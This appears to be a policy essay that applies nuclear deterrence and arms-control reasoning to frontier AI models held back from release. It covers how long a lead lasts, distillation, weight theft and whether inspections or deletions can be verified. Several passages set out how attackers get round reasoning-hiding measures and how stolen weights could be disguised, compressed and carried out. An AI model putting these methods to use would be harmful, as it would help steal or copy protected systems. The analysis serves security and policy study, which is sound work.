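If each of these four things independently has an 80% chance of being ready when a crisis comes, the chance that all four will be ready is 0.8^4, or about 41%. An owner can raise that figure by practising, but frequent practice involves more people and chips, which makes the model harder to keep secret.

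### How a model in reserve loses value

A stored nuclear warhead, if maintained, can destroy a city as easily after ten years as on the first day, even if rivals have built better warheads. A model's military value depends much more on what everyone else has. A model that finds flaws no other model can find is valuable for attack only until a rival's model can find the same flaws or until engineers, possibly those of the owner's own partners, repair them.

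Suppose a model could find 100 usable flaws in a rival's systems today, and the rival, unaware of the model, repairs 8% of the remaining flaws each month. After a year, 100 × 0.92^12, or about 37, are left. If the rival instead gets an equally good model after six months and doubles its monthly repair rate to 16%, about 61 flaws are left when it gets the model and about 21 at the end of the year.

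These figures cover only the flaws that existed at the start. New software brings new flaws, and the withheld model may be able to find those too, so the model keeps its value longer than any list of flaws it has produced. But once the rival has an equally capable model, it can check new software for flaws before installing it.

The decline in a withheld model's advantage weakens deterrence in a way that has no close nuclear equivalent. A rival that fears the model may only have to delay its attack for a year. The owner, knowing this, may feel pressure to use the model while the advantage lasts.

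### Models that are already at work

Models "in reserve" are unavailable to the public, but their owners often aren't saving them for later, despite what the term suggests. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview widely before the company announced it, and OpenAI's internal-only model was for research.

Unlike a warhead in storage, an unreleased model can help its owner develop the next one. If the model lets a company do research 20% faster, six months of internal use produce as much progress as 7.2 months of ordinary work, which puts the company about five weeks further ahead than if it had not used the model. This is why Amodei proposed a waiting period before developers use new models for such research.

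An internal model resembles an enrichment plant, which can make reactor fuel in peacetime and bomb material later. Rivals of a state with such a plant worry about what else the state may be making there. They have more reason to worry about a model, because research that looks entirely civilian may produce a stronger model with military uses, even if the owner didn't plan it.

A shelved model that nobody runs fits the word "reserve" better, but it is also likely to be the least ready, since nobody is practising with it, adapting it to new tools or learning what it can do.

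### The proposal that Europe build AI latency

In the Lawfare article *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) apply the idea of latency to countries that have no frontier model. They think Europe can't afford to compete with the United States and China at the frontier, citing an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a fully European set of digital technologies. But if Europe only buys American AI, it has nothing to fall back on when a supplier cuts it off.

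By AI latency they mean the ability to build a "good enough" replacement quickly in a crisis. A group of willing countries, each with a capable laboratory or company of its own, would

- run a permanent programme to adapt models with public weights
- share computing power and good datasets
- train people in every part of building a model
- practise switching between models in government services
- agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to a foreign company's models.

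A European model held in reserve is more like a stock of emergency fuel than like Japan's nuclear programme, and its main purpose is to keep services running. Ward-Jackson and McBride also expect it to provide some deterrence. It could deter by denial, because a foreign government gains less from cutting Europe off if Europe can replace what it has lost.

Suppose Europe would lose 100 units of value a month without access, or 1,200 over a year. With latent capacity, it would bear the full loss for two months and then run a replacement that does 70% of the work. Its loss over the year would be 2 × 100 + 10 × 30 = 500, so a threat to cut Europe off would be less than half as strong. Such a threat is plausible, since Britain's AISI had to go without Claude Mythos 5.1.

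A replacement of that quality might be good enough for translating documents or answering tax questions. It would be less useful for protecting hospitals from attackers with a frontier model, because how good the defender's model needs to be depends on what the attacker has.

The plan also depends on foreign companies more than the word "latency" suggests. Ward-Jackson and McBride offer Singapore's SEA-LION programme as an example to copy, and it builds on the American Llama and Chinese Qwen models. Europe would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but they will become outdated if the foreign companies stop publishing new ones. Europe also imports its most advanced AI chips, so it would need to have enough of them installed before a crisis, or the export restrictions that trigger the plan could also stop it from working.

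Strictly speaking, downloaded weights are a stock of finished models, and only the ability to train a new model from scratch counts as latency. The finished models would be useful in the first weeks of a crisis, while training a new one would take months. Europe would need both, and it makes sense to pay for the finished models first because they would be ready sooner.

Ward-Jackson and McBride rightly worry that the countries might fail to agree that a crisis has begun, and they want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. But Article 5 lets each member decide what help to give. Europe would do better to settle beforehand who can start the work and which chips they may use.

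Europe might also bargain with its latent capacity in the way Volpe describes, by offering not to build a rival model if Washington guarantees access to American ones. The threat would be much weaker than a nuclear one. Washington has opposed new nuclear powers for decades, while a European model for public services would mainly take some customers from American companies.

#### Reassuring a rival

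Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss how Europe would reassure its rivals, and it hardly needs to for the modest model they have in mind. Reassurance would become a problem if a country applied the same idea to models with serious military uses.

A latent nuclear state can sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admit inspectors and avoid work that only a bomb would require, such as preparing a test site. These steps are reassuring partly because changing course would take months, and others might notice in that time. A country that could train a dangerous model but hasn't can offer similar reassurance, since a large training run would occupy thousands of chips for months.

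The owner of a finished model can offer a rival much less assurance. It could start using the model within hours. Checks on its data centres might show that it was not running thousands of copies, but they could not rule out that it was running a few. The rival is therefore left in doubt whatever the owner intends, and Fuhrmann considers deterrence by doubt the form of latent deterrence most likely to provoke a political or military reaction.

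One way the owner can reassure a rival without having the model monitored is to use it to find flaws in software that both sides rely on and have them repaired. Each repair removes a possible means of attack, and the rival can check that the repair works. But the rival can't tell how many other flaws the owner has found and kept secret.

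## How long a lead lasts: copying, theft and secrecy

An owner's advantage ends when a rival has an equal model. The rival can develop one independently, train its own model on a released model's answers (distillation), or steal the owner's methods or weights. Withholding the model only partly blocks distillation and does not block the other routes.

| Route | What the rival needs | Does withholding block it? |
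|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Chips, data, researchers and time | No |
| Distillation | A large number of the model's answers, and chips to train on them | Mostly, as long as outsiders can't query the model |
| Stolen methods | An informant, a hacked message archive or a well-informed recruit, plus chips to train a model | No |
| Stolen weights | A way into the machines that hold them, plus chips to run the model | No, but it can make the file easier to guard |

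Rivals combine these routes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the combination "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. A developer that is a few months behind can distil the leader's public models and copy its proven efficiency tricks. It can also buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of their original price.

### Current estimates of the lag

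The most systematic estimate of how long a lead lasts comes from Epoch AI, which compares models that anyone can download (open-weight models) with closed ones on its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. The gap in ability averaged 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

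That method favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably weaker can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, then about eight months old) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, about five months old).

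*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on hacking ability only. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

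The second model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the 32-step network attack that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking even when new. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

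Amodei gives the longest figure, writing in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, also includes this statement.

These estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch compares open models with closed ones regardless of country, while Amodei compares countries. Most leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed. Amodei's "rarely more than" also sets a rough upper limit, so many leads could be shorter, and he doesn't name a test in that sentence. He may have had Anthropic's internal models in mind, which Epoch can't score. He was also arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and a shorter lead would make that sacrifice larger.

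Even a single model's lag depends on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Moonshot AI's July model, Kimi K3, came close to American models in general performance, but The Decoder reports that it was far behind the best of them at exploiting software flaws when AISI and CAISI tested it together. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. A lag based on general benchmarks is therefore probably too short for a withheld model with unusual hacking skill.

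Epoch's averaging also makes a difference. After an open model comes out, its lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it, and Epoch's average includes that waiting time. AISI counted only the time from one release to another.

An average lag is also a poor forecast for any one model. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jump in hacking ability shown by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lead of the same length can also mean a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. METR estimates, according to WPXI, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, and other developers have sped up similarly, the gap in ability between the leader and a rival six months behind is now about as large as a one-year lag would have meant a year ago.

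### Why release dates misstate the lead

Most of these estimates measure a lead from public release because outsiders rarely know when a developer finished training. Suppose developer A finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and rival B finishes and releases an equal model in October. A's lead is four months if measured from release, but eight months if measured from when each model was finished.

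More generally, if A holds its model for a months before release and B holds its own for b months,

real lead = apparent lead + a − b.

Here that is 4 + 4 − 0 = 8 months. If B had finished its model in July and kept it secret until October, the real lead would be 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 months. If B had finished it the previous December, the real lead would be 4 + 4 − 10 = −2 months, so B would have finished two months before A. An outsider who sees only the two release dates can't distinguish these cases. If B never releases its model, the outsider has only A's release date.

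The dates in the example are close to those of Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's real lead on that one skill was therefore at most about eight months, and about half of it had passed before the general release. But GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up on that skill, and it may be much further behind in everything else. The starting date is also approximate, because Anthropic was still producing new versions of the model after February.

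ChinaTalk estimates that comparing release dates understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The estimate is one writer's judgement, but its direction seems right for the models known so far. Epoch acknowledges that its method can miss unreleased models, so its figure may be too low. If a Chinese developer began to withhold its best models, that would push the error toward overstating the American lead.

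The error matters for policy. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. By that rule, a government that puts the lead at four months would allow half as long a slowdown as one that puts it at eight. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the reluctance to slow down comes more from fear of losing a race than from any measured gap. If so, a better estimate of the lead would change fewer minds than one might hope.

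### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This works best if the answers include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning.

Distillation is cheaper than ordinary training partly because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the search for solutions. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. Its developer pays for 100 attempts for each success it can train on. Once the finished model can solve such problems reliably, a rival gets a correct solution for the price of a single answer. Anthropic claims that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. That claim is reasonable for imitation alone, but a developer could go further by adding its own reinforcement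 learning.

According to ChinaTalk's summary, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation would cut that to about 6.5 months, in line with the lag that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives for China's best models.

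The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because the evidence is scarce. The institute relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its own R1 model into smaller ones, which may be a poor guide to copying a competitor's model through a customer interface. Clever engineering could also explain part of the recovery, though ChinaTalk doubts this because American developers can run more experiments and benefit from Chinese innovations.

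#### Anthropic's accusations

In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude. ChinaTalk reports that the February accusation covered about 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million came from a MiniMax campaign focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and accused Xiaomi of harvesting customers' coding sessions.

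If the average answer in the Alibaba campaign was 1,000 tokens long, the campaign collected about 150 billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run, but a very large set of worked examples for later training.

The counts come from Anthropic's own records and measure how many exchanges it attributes to each company, not how much any Chinese model improved as a result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and cites distillation in arguing for stricter policy towards China. Still, it is well placed to notice large numbers of accounts sending similar questions, and heavy copying of coding ability would fit the strength of Chinese models in coding.

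DeepSeek has responded to an earlier accusation that it trained on OpenAI's models. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025, it said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages that may have included text written by other companies' models. That answer is plausible, and such accusations are hard to settle because a model can come to resemble another by training on text from the open internet, without anyone querying the original. But the answer concerns only one model and doesn't address the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026.

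The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

#### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers and use classifiers to spot attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

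Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through overseas intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions.

Of a model's abilities, coding is the one that hiding its reasoning protects least from being copied. When a customer uses Claude to write software, the customer's computer has to receive the code Claude writes and the commands it issues. A rival can record that sequence, run tests to see which attempts worked, and train its own model on the successful ones.

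#### What withholding does to the lead

If nobody outside the developer can query a model, rivals can't distil it. They can still learn a little from any output the developer publishes, such as OpenAI's mathematical proofs. Unauthorised users could also collect its answers, as the group that got into Mythos Preview might have done.

Withholding can therefore lengthen the real lead. Suppose developer A starts holding each model for six months longer before release, and this delays rival B's progress by 6s months, where s is between 0 and 1. A's real lead grows by 6s months. Its apparent lead, counted from release, shrinks by 6(1 − s) months, because A's release is delayed by six months and B's model by only 6s. If s is one half, the real lead grows by three months and the apparent lead shrinks by three. An outsider who relied on release dates would wrongly conclude that B was catching up.

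Nobody knows the value of s. It is close to 1 if B relies on distillation for nearly everything and close to 0 if B does its own research. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that s is substantial for Chinese developers, and the article concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it. But delays can also encourage a rival to develop methods that don't depend on American models, which would lower s.

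Rivals can also benefit when the owner uses a withheld model for defence. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A rival could do the same with fixes for flaws that a withheld model had found, even if the rival could not have found those flaws itself. Getting fixes to users faster would reduce this risk, but the withheld model's owner doesn't fully control how quickly that happens.

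### Stealing the methods

A developer's methods include the network design, the mix of training data and the many small discoveries that make training work. They are harder to guard than the weights because most can be described briefly. An engineer can put an important one in an email or remember it after changing jobs, so limiting outgoing traffic does not protect them.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how the company's AI systems were designed. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Much information also spreads legally through blog posts, conversations and recruitment.

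Withholding a model doesn't keep its methods secret, because the staff knew them before training finished. Someone who steals the methods still has to train a model, which takes chips, data and months of work. That delay gives the owner some protection, but the thief can skip the owner's failed experiments and may improve on the original.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. The size of the weights gives the owner some protection, because they take time to copy out. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

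The thief can shorten the transfer by rounding each weight to half a byte before sending it. The model usually loses some accuracy but remains useful.

| Speed of the connection | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

Developers limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that stealing the weights takes longer. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. If a theft takes half a year, defenders have far more chances to notice it, and by the end the stolen model may be no better than one the thief could have built or downloaded.

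The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the model's legitimate output. Suppose a popular model sends its customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 32 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that output would get 0.32 megabits a second. Copying 2 terabytes would take about 580 days, or 145 days if the weights were first rounded to a quarter of their size. If a withheld model sends its few users only 10,000 tokens a second, its entire output is 0.32 megabits a second, so withholding helps protect the weights by letting the owner set a much tighter limit.

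But researchers need to move weights between machines for training and testing, and each transfer creates another copy to guard. An insider could also carry 2 terabytes out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. Labs therefore have to combine a traffic limit with locked rooms, staff checks, encryption and close control over who can read the weights.

#### Security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

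1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of the most capable state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations.

The difference between the last two levels matters for a withheld model because a state may attack hundreds of companies routinely but would probably give top priority to a model it believed could decide a conflict. Advertising a model's power in order to deter a rival therefore also gives the rival a reason to make stealing it a higher priority. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

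In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive frontier models. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods, according to Mathur. It is also replacing outside software with its own, which would leave fewer suppliers for an attacker to go through. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't distinguish trivial faults from serious ones, so it is a poor measure of how exposed the weights were. But any of the serious ones could have given an attacker a way in while earlier models were on the same systems.

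Isolation slows down researchers who have to use a restricted cluster and makes it harder for outside evaluators to get the access they need. It also protects only what is inside the cluster, so a copy left on an ordinary research machine would undo much of the benefit.

#### After a theft

A thief with the weights can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. The thief can also use the model to train smaller ones, which The Cipher Brief warns would let Chinese developers get around limits on their chip supply. If the stolen model was built to help with AI research, the thief might use it to develop the next model.

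The owner may not know about the theft, because its own file is still there. It could keep planning around an eight-month lead that it no longer has. The Cipher Brief adds that foreign hackers could know more about an American company's internal models than the American government does. Secrecy would then keep the model from the public and allied governments, but not from the rival it was meant to exclude.

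### How nuclear weapons spread

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Espionage played a large part. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and their first bomb was essentially a copy of it.

The Soviets therefore had the stolen design for about four years before the test, but they lacked plutonium. They had little uranium at first and relied partly on more than 100 tonnes that their teams had found in defeated Germany. Their first production reactor started only in June 1948, and they had enough plutonium for a bomb about a year later. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without espionage they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, the stolen design saved them two or three years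 at most, and they still had to make the plutonium.

Stolen training methods are like the stolen bomb design, because the thief still has to get the chips and train the model. But the delay is much shorter for AI. If the Institute for Progress is right, a country with one-sixteenth of its rival's computing power is about 13 months behind, and distillation halves that delay. Distillation has no good nuclear parallel. Scientists could learn from radioactive fallout what a rival's bomb had contained, but they still had to get the plutonium to build their own.

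A rival that steals a model's weights has the finished model and can make more copies, while the owner keeps the original. The rival needs only a few dozen chips to run it.

American intelligence overestimated how long the US lead in nuclear weapons would last. In 1948 the CIA thought that the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, which was almost four years too late, even though both countries needed large factories to build one. The whole lead in AI may be eight months. Misjudging it by that much would be just as serious, and stolen weights could cause such an error overnight.

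When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States already had well over 100 warheads, and the Soviet Union needed years to build a comparable stockpile. A shortage of chips could similarly limit a rival that stole a model's weights. With a sixteenth of the developer's computing power, the rival could run only about a sixteenth as many copies, though even a few would be enough to look for software flaws.

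## Where arms-control reasoning carries over and where it fails

Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear stockpiles, they began to negotiate limits. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to a 1972 agreement that froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers on each side for five years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles. New START, signed in 2010, capped the number of long-range nuclear warheads the United States and Russia could deploy. Several things made these agreements easier to reach than an agreement on AI models would be.

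### Why the nuclear treaties were workable

SALT I had only two parties, so each had one rival to watch and one balance of forces to negotiate. Adding a third country is still difficult. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Chinese state media report, repeats the objection that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. An AI agreement would need at least two governments and several competing companies.

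The negotiators also chose objects that they could count. Missile silos are large and fixed, so satellites can photograph them. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites. Under New START, every missile had its own identification number. The two sides exchanged lists, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year to check a sample of the missiles against the list. But an agreement restrains only what it counts. SALT I limited launchers, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on the number of AI chips would similarly leave developers free to train better models with the same chips.

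The Soviet Union built its missiles slowly, in a few large plants. A secret force would have taken years to assemble, giving the Americans time to notice and respond. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors stationed at one of these plants, in Votkinsk, checked what left its gates.

New missiles also need test flights, which a rival can follow by radar. SALT II, a 1979 agreement that the US Senate never approved, barred each side from encrypting the radio signals from its test flights if that would hinder verification. New START required the parties to exchange data from these signals for up to five launches a year. AI developers, however, test their models inside data centres, where outsiders cannot observe the tests.

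Finally, a long-range missile in a silo has no civilian use. Space rockets share much of the same technology, but nobody keeps them on alert in hardened silos.

Even these advantages did not make the treaties last, because good verification can show each side that the other is complying but can't make either side want to continue. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019. They extended New START for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. New START expired in February 2026.

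#### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that states can secretly break a ban on something that is hard to count or see. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

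Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not detect cheating and would expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both objections could apply to inspections of an AI developer.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to build less. Coe and Vaynman argue that they seldom do because the inspections needed to rule out secret cheating would reveal too much. They find the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Those inspectors would see more than the weapons they came to count. They might learn how to attack a base, for example, or how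 little ammunition it has.

An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows what determines how much inspection is enough. Suppose a state is considering a secret effort to arm, and let

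- λ be the chance that the effort succeeds within a given period
- τ be the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded
- k be the cost of the effort
- G be what the state gains from the new weapon, compared with getting caught
- S be the value of the agreement, which the state loses if its rival finds out.

If future benefits count as much as present ones, the state has no reason to cheat when

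(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the expected loss from ending the agreement, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With λ = 10%, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 20, the condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 8, so the rival needs at least a 33% chance of detecting the effort. If λ doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 88%.

Assume that the state can safely accept inspections with up to a 60% chance of detection, because anything more thorough would show its rival how to attack. An agreement is then possible only when arming is slow.

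In this model, the rival learns of a successful effort at once. That assumption is reasonable for a warship, but the owner of a withheld AI model can hide its success and keep benefiting from the agreement. If the rival never learns of the success, the first term on the left disappears, and the required chance of detection in the first example rises from 33% to 44%.

#### The historical evidence

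Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could reveal any serious cheating. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, so only inspectors could have monitored a limit on air forces. Britain refused such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and its safety depended on keeping that secret.

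The owner of a withheld model could have the same motive for refusing a test. If a rival overestimates the model, an accurate score would make the owner look weaker.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq could not be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes unless they searched his palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected his life, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

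The INF Treaty is a more hopeful case. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

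Government records from these cases leave little doubt that officials worried about exposing secrets, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. The INF Treaty's inspections were less intrusive than first proposed, but Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much inspections would harm them. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), it argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

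### Telling military from civil use

Almost all technology has both civil and military uses, yet states have agreed to limits on reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) therefore ask which features of a technology make its civil uses an obstacle to arms control.

Arms control is harder when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civil ones, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also harder when the technology is deeply built into the civilian economy and the armed forces, because inspectors will come across many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. It is hardest when both are true, because an inspection close enough to catch a cheat also exposes the most secrets.

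Language models are close to this worst case. The same weights can repair a hospital's software or break into it, depending on the prompt. Companies use models for programming, banking and medicine, so an inspector who could see everything a model was doing would also see a lot of private information.

Inspecting a withheld model would reveal less about users than inspecting a public one, because it has fewer of them, but it would reveal more of the developer's secrets, because the model probably uses its newest methods and may be helping to build the next model. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian companies own the sites and play no part in national security. American AI companies are civilian, but their unreleased models may be the best hacking tools their government could get, so civilian ownership offers less protection than it seems to.

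Training a model is easier to monitor than using it. Coe and Vaynman make a similar comparison between a ban on producing fissile material and a ban on turning it into bombs. Countries produce fissile material slowly, in a few large plants, so inspectors could monitor a ban on production without visiting many sensitive places. Turning the material into bombs takes little space or time, and a state could do it at any of its military bases, so inspectors would have to visit far more places. A large training run resembles producing fissile material, while loading a finished model onto a few chips is more like assembling the bomb.

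Their theory also suggests that a total ban would be the hardest kind of agreement to verify. A few hidden warheads matter little if each side may keep a hundred, but even one matters a great deal if neither may have any. Similarly, if two countries each have strong declared models, a slightly stronger hidden one may give its owner only a modest advantage, but that advantage may be large if both have promised to have no such models.

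A neutral inspector could reduce the danger of exposure by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and no body comparable to the IAEA exists for AI. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs could do part of the inspector's job by verifying a declared model's score.

### Models beside missiles, uranium and germs

| | Missiles | Fissile material | Pathogens | Trained models |
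|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, though mobile missiles are harder to find | By weight, with some error | Hardly, because a sample can grow | They can identify a file by its hash, but can't count hidden copies |
| Time to produce | Months or years | Months or years | Days or weeks from an existing sample | Months for a large training run, then hours or less per copy |
| Cost of another copy | Often millions of dollars | Nearly as much as the first batch | Very little | Almost nothing |
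| Are tests visible? | Yes, radar can follow test flights | A nuclear explosion is, but work on the material is not | Rarely, because laboratory work can look medical | No |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors watch crews crush, burn or blow up each missile | Inspectors can measure uranium as operators dilute it | They can watch the destruction of a known stock, but not rule out another vial | They can watch the deletion of a known file, but not rule out another copy |
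| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly governments, and some companies | Governments, universities, hospitals and companies | Mostly companies |

Training a model resembles producing fissile material because it requires scarce equipment and takes months. A trained model is more like a pathogen because it is small, is easy to copy and hide, and has many legitimate uses.

The comparison with pathogens has limits. Someone with a vial of anthrax needs little equipment to grow more, but the owner of a hidden model needs thousands of chips to use it at scale. Pathogens also remain dangerous for decades, whereas a model may lose much of its military value within a year or two as rivals catch up. Experience with biological weapons is therefore a reason for caution about bans on possession, but a less useful guide to limits on training.

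### Why nobody can prove a deletion

An owner can prove that a particular machine no longer holds a model by using a proof of secure erasure. An inspector sends the machine enough random data to fill all of its storage, then asks questions that it can answer only if it has kept every byte. Random data can't be compressed, so no room is left for the model. Filling 100 terabytes at a gigabyte a second would take about 28 hours.

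The proof covers only the storage that the inspector knows about. A copy of the model might also be on a drive in a safe, on a partner's server or on a computer in another country. Even an honest owner may not know where every copy is, because researchers make backups and move files between machines, and a thief may have taken the weights unnoticed. If there are 200 places where a forgotten copy might be, each with an independent 1% chance of holding one, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

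OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. An outsider could confirm that it was no longer running on a particular set of machines, but not that every copy was gone. Deleting the model would also leave the developer with the training data and methods, which it can use to train a similar model in a few months.

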